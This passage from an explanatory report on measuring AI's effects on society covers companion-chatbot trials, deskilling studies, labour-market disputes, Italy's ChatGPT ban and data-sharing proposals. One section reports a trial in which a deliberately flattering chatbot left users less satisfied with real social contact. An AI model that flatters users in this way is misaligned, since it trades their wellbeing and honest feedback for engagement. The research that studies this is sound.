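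The comparison between versions is randomized, but its results are adjusted for daily use. At equal use, people with either voice ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people with text. But the voices also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 4.4 with text), so the adjustment removes part of the effect of offering a voice. A company deciding whether to offer one needs the effect without this adjustment (the intention-to-treat effect).

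Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socializing. Since every participant had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out the holidays or the season as the cause. They also first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline included any dependence that developed during that week.

### Friendly and flattering chatbots

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute had 1,996 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Each person talked to one of five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, which ranged from cold and formal to effusive. The researchers varied how much each version acted like a friend by changing the strength of a steering vector,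 a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

People found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Developers who train chatbots on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly one in the long run. Yet the friendlier versions left people about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session, those who used a friendlier version were not significantly more or less inclined to seek AI companionship a month later.

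Kirk and colleagues see early signs of dependence in this pattern, because people wanted more of something they enjoyed less. They classified 23% of participants as fitting it, with one extra case for every 23 people given a friendlier version rather than a colder one. But the sadness rose mainly in the final week, before participants lost access, so it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a sign of attachment growing over the month. Friendliness made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05).

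In a later trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans either to use no chatbot or to discuss personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. Over three weeks, people with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They spent just as much time with other people, though a change in habits might take longer to appear.

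*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their survey answers, or one that knew nothing about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The trial had no group that did not chat, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row.

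### What drop-out can hide

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in Fang's trial completed it. To see why that matters, suppose a trial gives 100 people a chatbot for a month and has another 100 go without. Everyone in the second group answers the final survey, and 25 are lonely. In the chatbot group, 20 people don't answer, and 24 of the remaining 80 are lonely, or 30%. The chatbot seems to have raised loneliness by 5 percentage points, but the true difference depends on how many of the missing 20 are lonely.

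| Assumption about the missing 20 | Lonely in the chatbot group | Difference from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| None is lonely | 24 of 100 | −1 point |
| 30% are lonely, like those who stayed | 30 of 100 | +5 points |
| All are lonely | 44 of 100 | +19 points |

The range runs from a slight benefit to serious harm. It is 20 points wide because 20% of the group went missing. If both groups lose people, the width is the sum of the shares missing from each. Chance widens the range further, to about −13 to +32. Recruiting more people would reduce the part due to chance but not the 20 points due to missing people.

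The extremes are unlikely, so it helps to ask how unusual the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. Here the effect disappears if only 1 of the 20 was lonely. That could happen if people left because their social lives had improved, but it would be surprising otherwise.

Fang's trial lost 61% of its participants. If two groups each lost that share, the range of possible effects on a yes-or-no outcome would be about 123 percentage points wide, out of a possible 200. Small differences among the missing participants could also erase the trial's small effects. People who used the neutral voice finished 0.04 points less lonely than people who used text. If the missing people from the neutral-voice group were 0.025 points lonelier than those missing from the text group, the difference across everyone enrolled would be zero.

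Some of this loss came from the trial's own rules. The researchers excluded people who skipped the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session or completed a main survey more than 72 hours after it was sent. Such rules remove many light users, who belong in any estimate of what happens when people get access. Kirk and colleagues allowed one missed session a week and paid by the hour with weekly bonuses, whereas Fang's participants received $100 for completing the full study. Kirk's trial kept 91% of those who started, and that retention rate would shrink the range to about 18 points.

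Drop-out is especially worrying when it differs between groups, because that suggests the treatment itself made people leave. Kirk and colleagues checked for this and found no difference between their groups.

### Skill after the AI is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how well pupils did maths after losing access to AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or neither. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than those without AI.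 The practice results alone would have made both versions look very successful.

Following only the users can miss effects on other people. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a later ten-week trial in Turkey in which randomly chosen teachers from a group of 193 received a ChatGPT-based assistant. The researchers also followed more than 2,800 pupils. One researcher suspects that the lesson materials were not good enough because teachers let the assistant produce them with too little input of their own.

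People can do worse when AI is taken away even if they haven't lost a skill. In a reading task in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had AI help and 83 did not, and then everyone worked alone on the last three problems. The AI group solved 76% of these, compared with 89% for the other group, and skipped more. People don't forget how to read during an experiment, so the AI group had probably become less willing to make the effort, or had practised less on the earlier problems. Bastani's pupils may likewise have failed to learn something rather than lost what they knew.

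The best-known evidence of lost skill concerns experienced doctors. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and others of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They used it in only some examinations, and the study looked only at those done without it. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

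The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, and the patients before and after differed. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the fall is more striking. But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

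A Norwegian follow-up found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With AI | After |
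|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the software was statistically significant. Most of the apparent lasting gain in their last figure disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. The three who had found growths least often at the start did only 56 of the 476 final examinations.

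Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors also found advanced adenomas as often as before, so they may have missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure does not count. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a loss, since the interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

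The inexperienced doctors would normally have improved during the roughly 17 months between their first and third phases, so unchanged results could mean that experience made up for a loss of skill. Detecting that loss would require a comparison group of trainees who never had the software.

### A year with an AI companion

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about 12 months. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 (37%) answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using the service. People who used it intensely at the start tended to keep doing so, and more intense use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for much of that association. The researchers corrected for drop-out when analysing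 how use changed, but this correction depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

The study measured chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing together in its second survey, so it can't show which changed first. Spending time with a chatbot may have kept people from their friends, or they may have lost touch with friends and then turned to the chatbot. In the first survey, people chose a single main reason for using chatbots, but in the second they rated each reason separately, so the answers can't directly show whether companionship became more important.

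Heavy users may also differ from light users in ways that affect their wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. To know whether isolation came first, researchers would need to measure people's social networks before they start using AI companions.

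During a year-long study of a commercial product, the company may change the model at any time. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running a fixed model themselves, but it was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Researchers who study a live product can at least record the model version at each survey, as they would in a field trial.

The unexposed group is also shrinking. A third of Kirk's participants had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that such use is growing. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots, researchers can still compare different kinds of chatbot, but they cannot easily compare users with non-users.

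Chatbot outages let researchers see how people react to briefly losing access. Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* describes UK AI Security Institute research on an online community for users of AI companions, whose members reported anxiety, disrupted sleep and other "symptoms of withdrawal" when the chatbots went down. People who post about an outage are probably the most upset by it. A study already under way when an outage happened could ask all its participants how it affected them.

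### From four weeks to several years

A four-week trial can detect effects that appear quickly and put a limit on their size, but it can't show whether they will last. In Kirk's trial, the friendlier versions' lead in engagement shrank by about 0.36 points per session. If the lead kept shrinking at that rate, it would be gone by about session 31, after six weeks, and people would then come to prefer the colder versions. If it levelled off, the friendlier versions might stay slightly ahead for years.

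The result for emotional health has the same limitation. The interval makes a decline of more than 0.05 standard deviations over the month unlikely. A one-time decline of that size would hardly matter, but if it recurred every month, it would reach 0.6 standard deviations in a year, which would be serious. Nothing in the trial suggests such a decline, but four weeks of data can't rule it out.

A better way to study effects over years is a standing panel, a large, representative group of people whom researchers survey and test regularly, whether or not they use AI. If researchers recruit the panel before a product spreads, they can measure everyone before their first use. They can then record who adopts the product and when, and compare adopters' later results with their own earlier trend and with the results of people who haven't adopted it yet. Because adopters will still differ from others,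 the organizers could offer early access by lottery to panel members who want it. Regular tests without AI would show whether skills were fading.

The hard part of following people over months is keeping them in the study. A panel that retains 90% of its members from each quarterly survey to the next has 43% left after two years, so it would need about 2,300 recruits to finish with 1,000. With 97% retention, it would have 78% left and need about 1,300. Spending on retention is therefore likely to do more good than spending on extra recruits, especially since extra recruits don't reduce the bias caused by people leaving.

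Researchers have largely missed the chance to recruit adults before they first use today's chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, so a panel on companions would have to start with younger children. Few teams could sustain such a panel alone, so sharing one makes sense. The same early measurements of loneliness, skills and habits could serve many studies, including studies of products that don't exist yet.

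## Attributing changes in society to AI

A fall in hiring across a country is much harder to trace to AI than a change in one person who uses a chatbot. In a trial, researchers can compare people who have AI with people who don't. That comparison works less well for a whole economy, because AI can also affect people who never use it, since their employers, competitors and customers may use it.

Hardly any group of office workers is untouched by AI. In a late-2024 survey of Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) found that about 40% of those whose employers neither encouraged nor supplied chatbots had still used them at work. AI's effects also spill over from users to others. Suppose a law firm adopts AI, wins clients from a rival that hasn't, and grows from 100 lawyers to 105 while the rival shrinks from 100 to 95. A comparison of the two firms would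 suggest that AI added 10 jobs, though the total number of jobs hasn't changed.

AI began to spread at about the same time as other economic shocks. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eight months after US interest rates began to rise and while technology firms were cutting back after the pandemic. Natural disasters and seasonal swings also move the unemployment figures, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). Firms also adopted AI gradually. The share of surveyed Texas firms using it rose from 40% to two-thirds in the two years to May 2026, according to Smith's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (2026), so a study that ends in 2024 covers a change that was still under way.

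### Scoring occupations by exposure

Economists have debated these problems mostly in relation to jobs. Many of their studies start from AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is doing. One widely used score comes from a 2024 paper by Tyna Eloundou and others, who rated whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. If a bookkeeper has 20 tasks, and a model could halve the time for 8 of them alone and for another 6 with extra software, the score is (8 + 0.5 × 6) ÷ 20 = 0.55.

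Other scores, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, count what people actually use AI for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now has an official version too, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

A high AI exposure score doesn't show that employers use AI, or that faster work leads to fewer jobs. Exposed occupations also tend to require more education and to be easier to do from home. Comparing them with unexposed occupations is therefore largely a comparison of office work with manual work, and the two can change differently for many reasons other than AI.

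### Young workers in American payrolls

The dispute began with a finding from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms and sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou's exposure score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 89 ÷ 110). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

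Older workers show no comparable gap, which suggests that the occupations were not in general decline. A general decline would be expected to reduce older workers' employment too. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young people lost or left their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. Young people's employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

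A 19% shortfall in exposed jobs among workers aged 22 to 25 barely changes total employment. These workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs in 2022, so the shortfall comes to about 1% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19).

The main weakness is that the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed jobs relative to the American economy. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap between the most and least exposed fifths of only 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024 (interval 5.5 points lower to 1.1 higher), compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did worse in the ADP data and much better in the survey. A change in the survey's weighting may explain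 part of this, and young people may also have found work at firms outside the ADP sample. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive and don't claim to estimate AI's effect.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, within the same 11 exposed occupations, from software development to teaching. This avoids comparing office work with manual work. They linked answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

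Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers didn't. Records show that the entire gap existed before ChatGPT, so a comparison at a single later date could wrongly suggest that AI raised pay. Difference-in-differences estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero, with confidence intervals that exclude average effects larger than 2%.

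Denmark, like the United States, has lost early-career jobs in several occupations exposed to AI. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce their share of early-career staff more than other workplaces did, and the confidence interval excludes a difference larger than a third of a percentage point. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, chatbot adoption there could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points of the national fall in that share of about 0.6 points, or roughly a quarter.

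That limit holds only if AI affects only the workplaces that adopt it. Employers might stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if they haven't adopted it yet. Workplaces with and without AI would then both shrink, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility but think spillovers are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. But everyone in the survey already had a job in one of the occupations studied, so their answers are weak evidence about hiring. The study also compares workplaces with more AI use to workplaces with less, not to workplaces with none. Its records end before AI agents had spread widely.

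### A stable job mix and earlier trends

If AI were automating work on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs it can most easily do, as Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains. Researchers at Yale used this reasoning to study how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the shift began before AI spread at work. The pace resembled the early years of the personal computer and the internet, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). Scores of how exposed occupations are to AI had no visible connection with employment or unemployment. The lab found the same in its update of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on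 Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it does little to rule out the ADP finding, because a loss of about 1% of jobs, all held by young workers, would hardly change the mix of occupations in the whole economy.

The Stanford institute SIEPR calculates that unemployment since 2022 has risen slightly less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points). Taken literally, this means exposure lowered unemployment by 0.08 points, but a difference that small is best treated as zero. Because the calculation covers all ages, it can miss effects limited to one age group, as can measures of the job mix.

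A more direct challenge to the ADP finding concerns timing. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, which found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations but that the fall began in 2022, when few employers could have replaced anyone with a chatbot. Rising interest rates fit that date better. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

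### When the comparison group decides the answer

An invented example shows how researchers with the same data could reach opposite conclusions. The table shows employment of people under 26 in three jobs, with 2022 set at 100. Chatbots can do much of the clerks' work but very little of the work in the other two jobs.

| | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 | Change 2018–2022 | Change 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
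| Customer-service clerks | 104 | 100 | 92 | −4 | −8 |
| Care assistants | 96 | 100 | 104 | +4 | +4 |
| Kitchen fitters | 104 | 100 | 88 | −4 | −12 |

With care assistants as the comparison group, the estimated effect of AI on the clerks is −8 − 4 = −12 points. With kitchen fitters, it is −8 − (−12) = +4 points, so AI seems to have created jobs.

Researchers can measure earlier trends by pretending that chatbots arrived earlier, on a "placebo date", and checking whether the method still finds an effect. With a placebo date of 2018, the comparison with care assistants gives −4 − 4 = −8 points by 2022, before chatbots could have caused a change. Most of the −12 points may therefore come from an older trend. If that trend would have continued without AI, AI's effect was −12 − (−8) = −4 points.

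The kitchen fitters pass the same test, since −4 − (−4) = 0. But suppose they lost work after 2022 because higher interest rates stopped people from renovating. The comparison would then give an estimate with the wrong sign, despite passing the test. Checking earlier trends can rule out a bad comparison group but can't confirm that a group is good, because the earlier data don't include later shocks.

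### Checks on the payroll result

The same tests give mixed results for the ADP data, depending on the placebo date, so reporting only one date would be misleading. Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of jobs back to 2018. The most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, because office work survived the pandemic better, but had lost that lead by November 2022. A placebo date in mid-2020 would therefore attribute a relative fall of about 13 points in employment to AI before ChatGPT existed. A placebo date in 2018 or 2019 would show almost no effect.

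After 2022, the gap widened by about another 17 points over more than three years. This is harder to explain as the end of a pandemic boom, because a return to normal should have stopped once it reached normal levels. The gap also kept widening after interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

The researchers also adjusted for other ways in which the occupations differ. The intervals here follow from the published standard errors.

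| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap rather than created it. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

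Adjusting for education matters much more. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, about −18 and −9, as the ends of a range, and the data alone can't show which end is nearer the truth.

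Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth also fell by 10% to 13% under each of five alternative exposure scores. This is limited evidence that AI caused the decline, because a shock to office work in general would probably show up under any score that ranks office jobs highly. Comparing places where people use AI more and less is a better test. In the states with the heaviest use of Claude, employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19%, and it fell least in the states with the lightest use. But states where people use AI heavily may also differ in their industries, so this comparison isn't decisive either.

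### Where the dispute stands

*Generative AI*, a summary that Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But it finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In France, as in Denmark, a decline appears when comparing occupations but not when comparing firms. Much of the disagreement between the American and Danish studies may therefore come from what they compare rather than which country they study.

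Two American papers from September 2026 disagree about employment among new graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), from the Census Bureau, finds that employment among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings 13% lower, partly because they went into lower-paying industries. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. They compared that summer only with earlier summers, because graduate unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months every year. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the conclusion.

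Both papers could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons average over all recent graduates. If the employment rate fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would fall by 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. They also tested whether unemployment in 2026 varied with an occupation's AI exposure or its scope for remote work, and found some evidence of a link with remote work. But that test groups people by occupation, while the Census paper groups them by degree. A computing graduate who takes a worse-paid job in a shop would count as exposed only in the Census paper, and wouldn't count as unemployed because they have a job. Fairlie and Wu also left out anyone who had gone back to studying, as people often do when they can't find work.

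AI can affect a firm's workforce even when total employment there doesn't change. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, by Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), separates two effects of adoption: the firm may become more productive and expand, while AI takes over tasks from particular kinds of worker. If a firm of 100 people adds 6 jobs through growth and cuts 6 junior ones, it still employs 100 people.

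As of December 2026, the evidence is strong that AI has not caused widespread job losses, and fairly strong that hiring of young people has weakened in exposed occupations in several countries. AI is a plausible cause of part of that weakness. The best reasons to think so are that the gap has kept widening and is concentrated in work that people hand over to AI. The best reason for doubt is that the decline was no larger at Danish workplaces that had adopted chatbots, though that evidence is two years old. Repeating the Danish study with records from 2026 would do more to settle the question than another exposure score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't make the same comparison because ADP removes the firms' identities, so nobody can match the firms to data on AI use.

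### When a government switches AI off

A natural experiment could avoid most of these arguments, and one occurred in Italy. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked the service there until 28 April. The order was unrelated to how Italian workers were doing, so other European countries make a reasonable comparison group.

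David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT twice. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they compared more than 8,000 software developers and found that Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they studied more than 36,000 developers and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. Although the ban was a clean event imposed from outside, its estimated effect still depended heavily on whose work the researchers counted.

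The first paper also found that Italians quickly turned to tools to bypass the block. If half of users did so, comparing countries would capture only about half of the effect of losing ChatGPT. The comparison is also weak because the ban was short. Italy has a public holiday on 25 April that most of Europe doesn't share, which removes about a twentieth of the working time in a four-week window.

The Italian ban is almost useless for settling the dispute about jobs, because employers don't redesign graduate recruitment over four weeks without a chatbot. Taking away a tool that people have just learned to use also isn't the reverse of introducing it, since they lose time adjusting. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 has the same limits and addresses a narrower question. Hua points out that studies of the ban compare having AI with not having it, whereas Fable 5's users only had to switch models.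 A natural experiment on employment would need access to differ between similar places for years, which a government seems unlikely to cause by accident.

### Fewer computer science students

Newspapers usually attribute changes in society to AI before there is evidence that AI caused them. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at US universities was more than 12% lower than a year earlier. Business Standard reported the figures, from the National Student Clearinghouse, under the title *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrolment in these programmes fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly.

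The contrast with other subjects rules out a general fall in student numbers, but not causes other than AI that affected computing in particular, such as the weak technology job market after the pandemic. Graduate programmes in computing also depend heavily on students from abroad, so visa policy could also explain their larger loss. Some students may have moved to new degrees in AI or data science that the statistics count in other categories.

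Total enrolment also responds slowly to change, because it combines choices that students made over several years. Suppose each of four undergraduate classes holds a quarter of the students and nobody changes subject. For the total to fall by 12% in a year, the incoming class would have to be 48% smaller than the one that had just graduated. A drop that large would be remarkable, so some existing students probably switched as well. Counts of applicants and of students changing subject would show much more precisely when the change began.

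Even if AI is responsible for the fall in computing students, the headline may be wrong about the mechanism. Students choose degrees based on the jobs they expect to find in four years, and those expectations depend partly on news coverage. Computing could lose students because people believe that AI is taking programmers' jobs, whether or not it is. Citing the fall as proof that the jobs have gone would then be circular, because the belief that they were going caused the fall. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask applicants what they had considered studying and why they changed their minds. They could also check whether other degrees exposed to AI, such as accounting, lost students at the same time.

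### A week of outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

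Clusters like this are less surprising than they seem. Suppose large organizations have, on average, one outage a week that makes the national news, and that each outage is independent of the others. The chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. The 17% figure is the relevant one when a reporter starts from the worst week of the year, because that week was selected for its high number of outages.

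AI may still have played a part. According to the same report, organizations are hurrying to fix security flaws that AI has found, and a rushed fix can break the system it is meant to protect. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching. Investigators could check this claim against records of who found the flaw, when staff installed the fix and what failed afterwards. Even if the claim is true, it would not show that AI caused the other outages. It also would not show that AI made the agency worse off, because an attacker might have used the flaw if nobody had fixed it. To find out whether such failures are becoming more common, researchers would have to compare outages per thousand fixes before and after AI started finding flaws in large numbers.

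### From coincidence to a traced cause

The table orders these kinds of evidence roughly by how much they rule out.

| Evidence | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two things happened at about the same time | Computing lost students as AI spread | Almost anything else that changed in those years |
| Someone involved blames AI | Employers give AI as the reason for job cuts | They may prefer that reason to the real one |
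| The change is larger where exposure is higher | Young workers in ADP's payroll data | Exposed jobs differ in other ways |
| The pattern survives placebo dates and other comparisons | The ADP gap, which passes some of these tests | A new shock may hit the same jobs |
| Adopters changed differently from similar non-adopters | Danish workplaces, where no difference appeared | AI may affect non-adopters too |
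| Access changed for an outside reason | Italy's ban | The effect may be brief, or people may get round the change |
| Records link a particular use of AI to a particular result | The NSA outage, if records confirm the official account | The case may be rare |

Employers' own explanations for job cuts deserve particular caution. Axios reports that US employers linked 17,375 job cuts to AI between January and September 2025. That count may be too high, because a struggling employer may blame new technology to avoid admitting that sales are falling. It may also be far too low, because the weakness among young workers comes from reduced hiring, which employers don't announce as job cuts.

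Tracing the chain of causes from an AI system to a harm gives the most convincing evidence about a single event, but it is little help in estimating how often such events occur. A claim about society needs statistics as well. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link records of where AI is used with records of harm, so that an investigator can start from either the use or the harm.

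Courts ask a different question. A person who sues over an injury usually has to show that it would, more likely than not, have been avoided if the defendant had acted properly. Average effects bear on this only indirectly. Suppose that each year 10 in a million people who don't use chatbots have a certain psychiatric crisis, compared with 15 in a million otherwise similar people who do. If chatbots cause the difference, they account for 5 of every 15 crises among users. In general,

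share of cases due to AI = (risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio

which here is (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or one-third. A 50% increase in crises would alarm any health ministry, but on these figures alone a given user's crisis was probably not the chatbot's doing. The share passes one-half only when the risk more than doubles. Even this rule is rough, because AI might also bring forward crises that would have happened later anyway, and the formula misses those.

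Evidence about the individual can outweigh the statistics in either direction. If a man with no history of illness stopped taking his medication the day after a chatbot told him to, the transcript could persuade a court even if chatbots made no difference on average. An average effect of zero could mean that chatbots never cause a crisis, or that they prevent as many as they cause. In the second case, the benefit to other people would not make up for the harm to the man who is suing.

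## Getting the data that measurement needs

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether AI software that screens job applications is turning away older people. The developer of the underlying model knows which versions it released. The cloud company that runs the model knows how heavily each customer uses it. The maker of the screening software has the scores it gave applicants, employers know whom they hired, and a public agency receives the complaints. None of them can answer the question alone, and most have a reason not to share their data.

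One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the models behind ChatGPT, runs them and makes the application, so it has nearly all the data except what happened to users afterwards. In other cases, the records are split between companies. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning application built on GPT-4. Duolingo receives its users' data, and OpenAI's servers process it too, but companies like Duolingo often expect the host not to look at it. Rao and colleagues add that developers may not know how people use their models unless the companies that build on them track this and report back. Employers also miss some AI use, because staff sometimes use personal accounts for work.

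### Why the records need linking

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop sort the information into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers which industries and products have adopted which models. Application-use information covers what people do with those products, and incident and impact information covers the resulting harm or benefit. They argue that governments should link all three, because showing that AI caused an outcome requires evidence for each step from the model to that outcome.

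In the hiring example, suppose ten employers face seemingly unconnected complaints of age discrimination, and an investigator learns from usage records that eight of them use the same screening product. How much this means depends on how common the product is. If 20% of all employers use it, the chance of finding it at eight or more of ten randomly chosen employers is less than one in 10,000. The pattern would give the investigator a reason to request that product's scores, but it wouldn't prove that the software discriminates, since large employers may be more likely both to buy it and to attract complaints.

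Linked records also help identify who should fix a problem. If several products built on one model show the same bias, the model's developer should probably fix it. If only one product does, that product's maker is more likely to be at fault.

Stein and colleagues list data points that governments could start requesting, each with a drawback. These are some of them:

| Data point | What it could show | Drawback |
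|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | How fast AI is spreading | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Heavy reliance on a few systems in a critical sector | May reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Minutes of downtime | Harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already pushes companies to avoid outages |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Which uses regulators should look at first | Commercially sensitive |
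| Anonymized conversations, shared with consent | Flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and people who know they are sharing may differ from others |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures |

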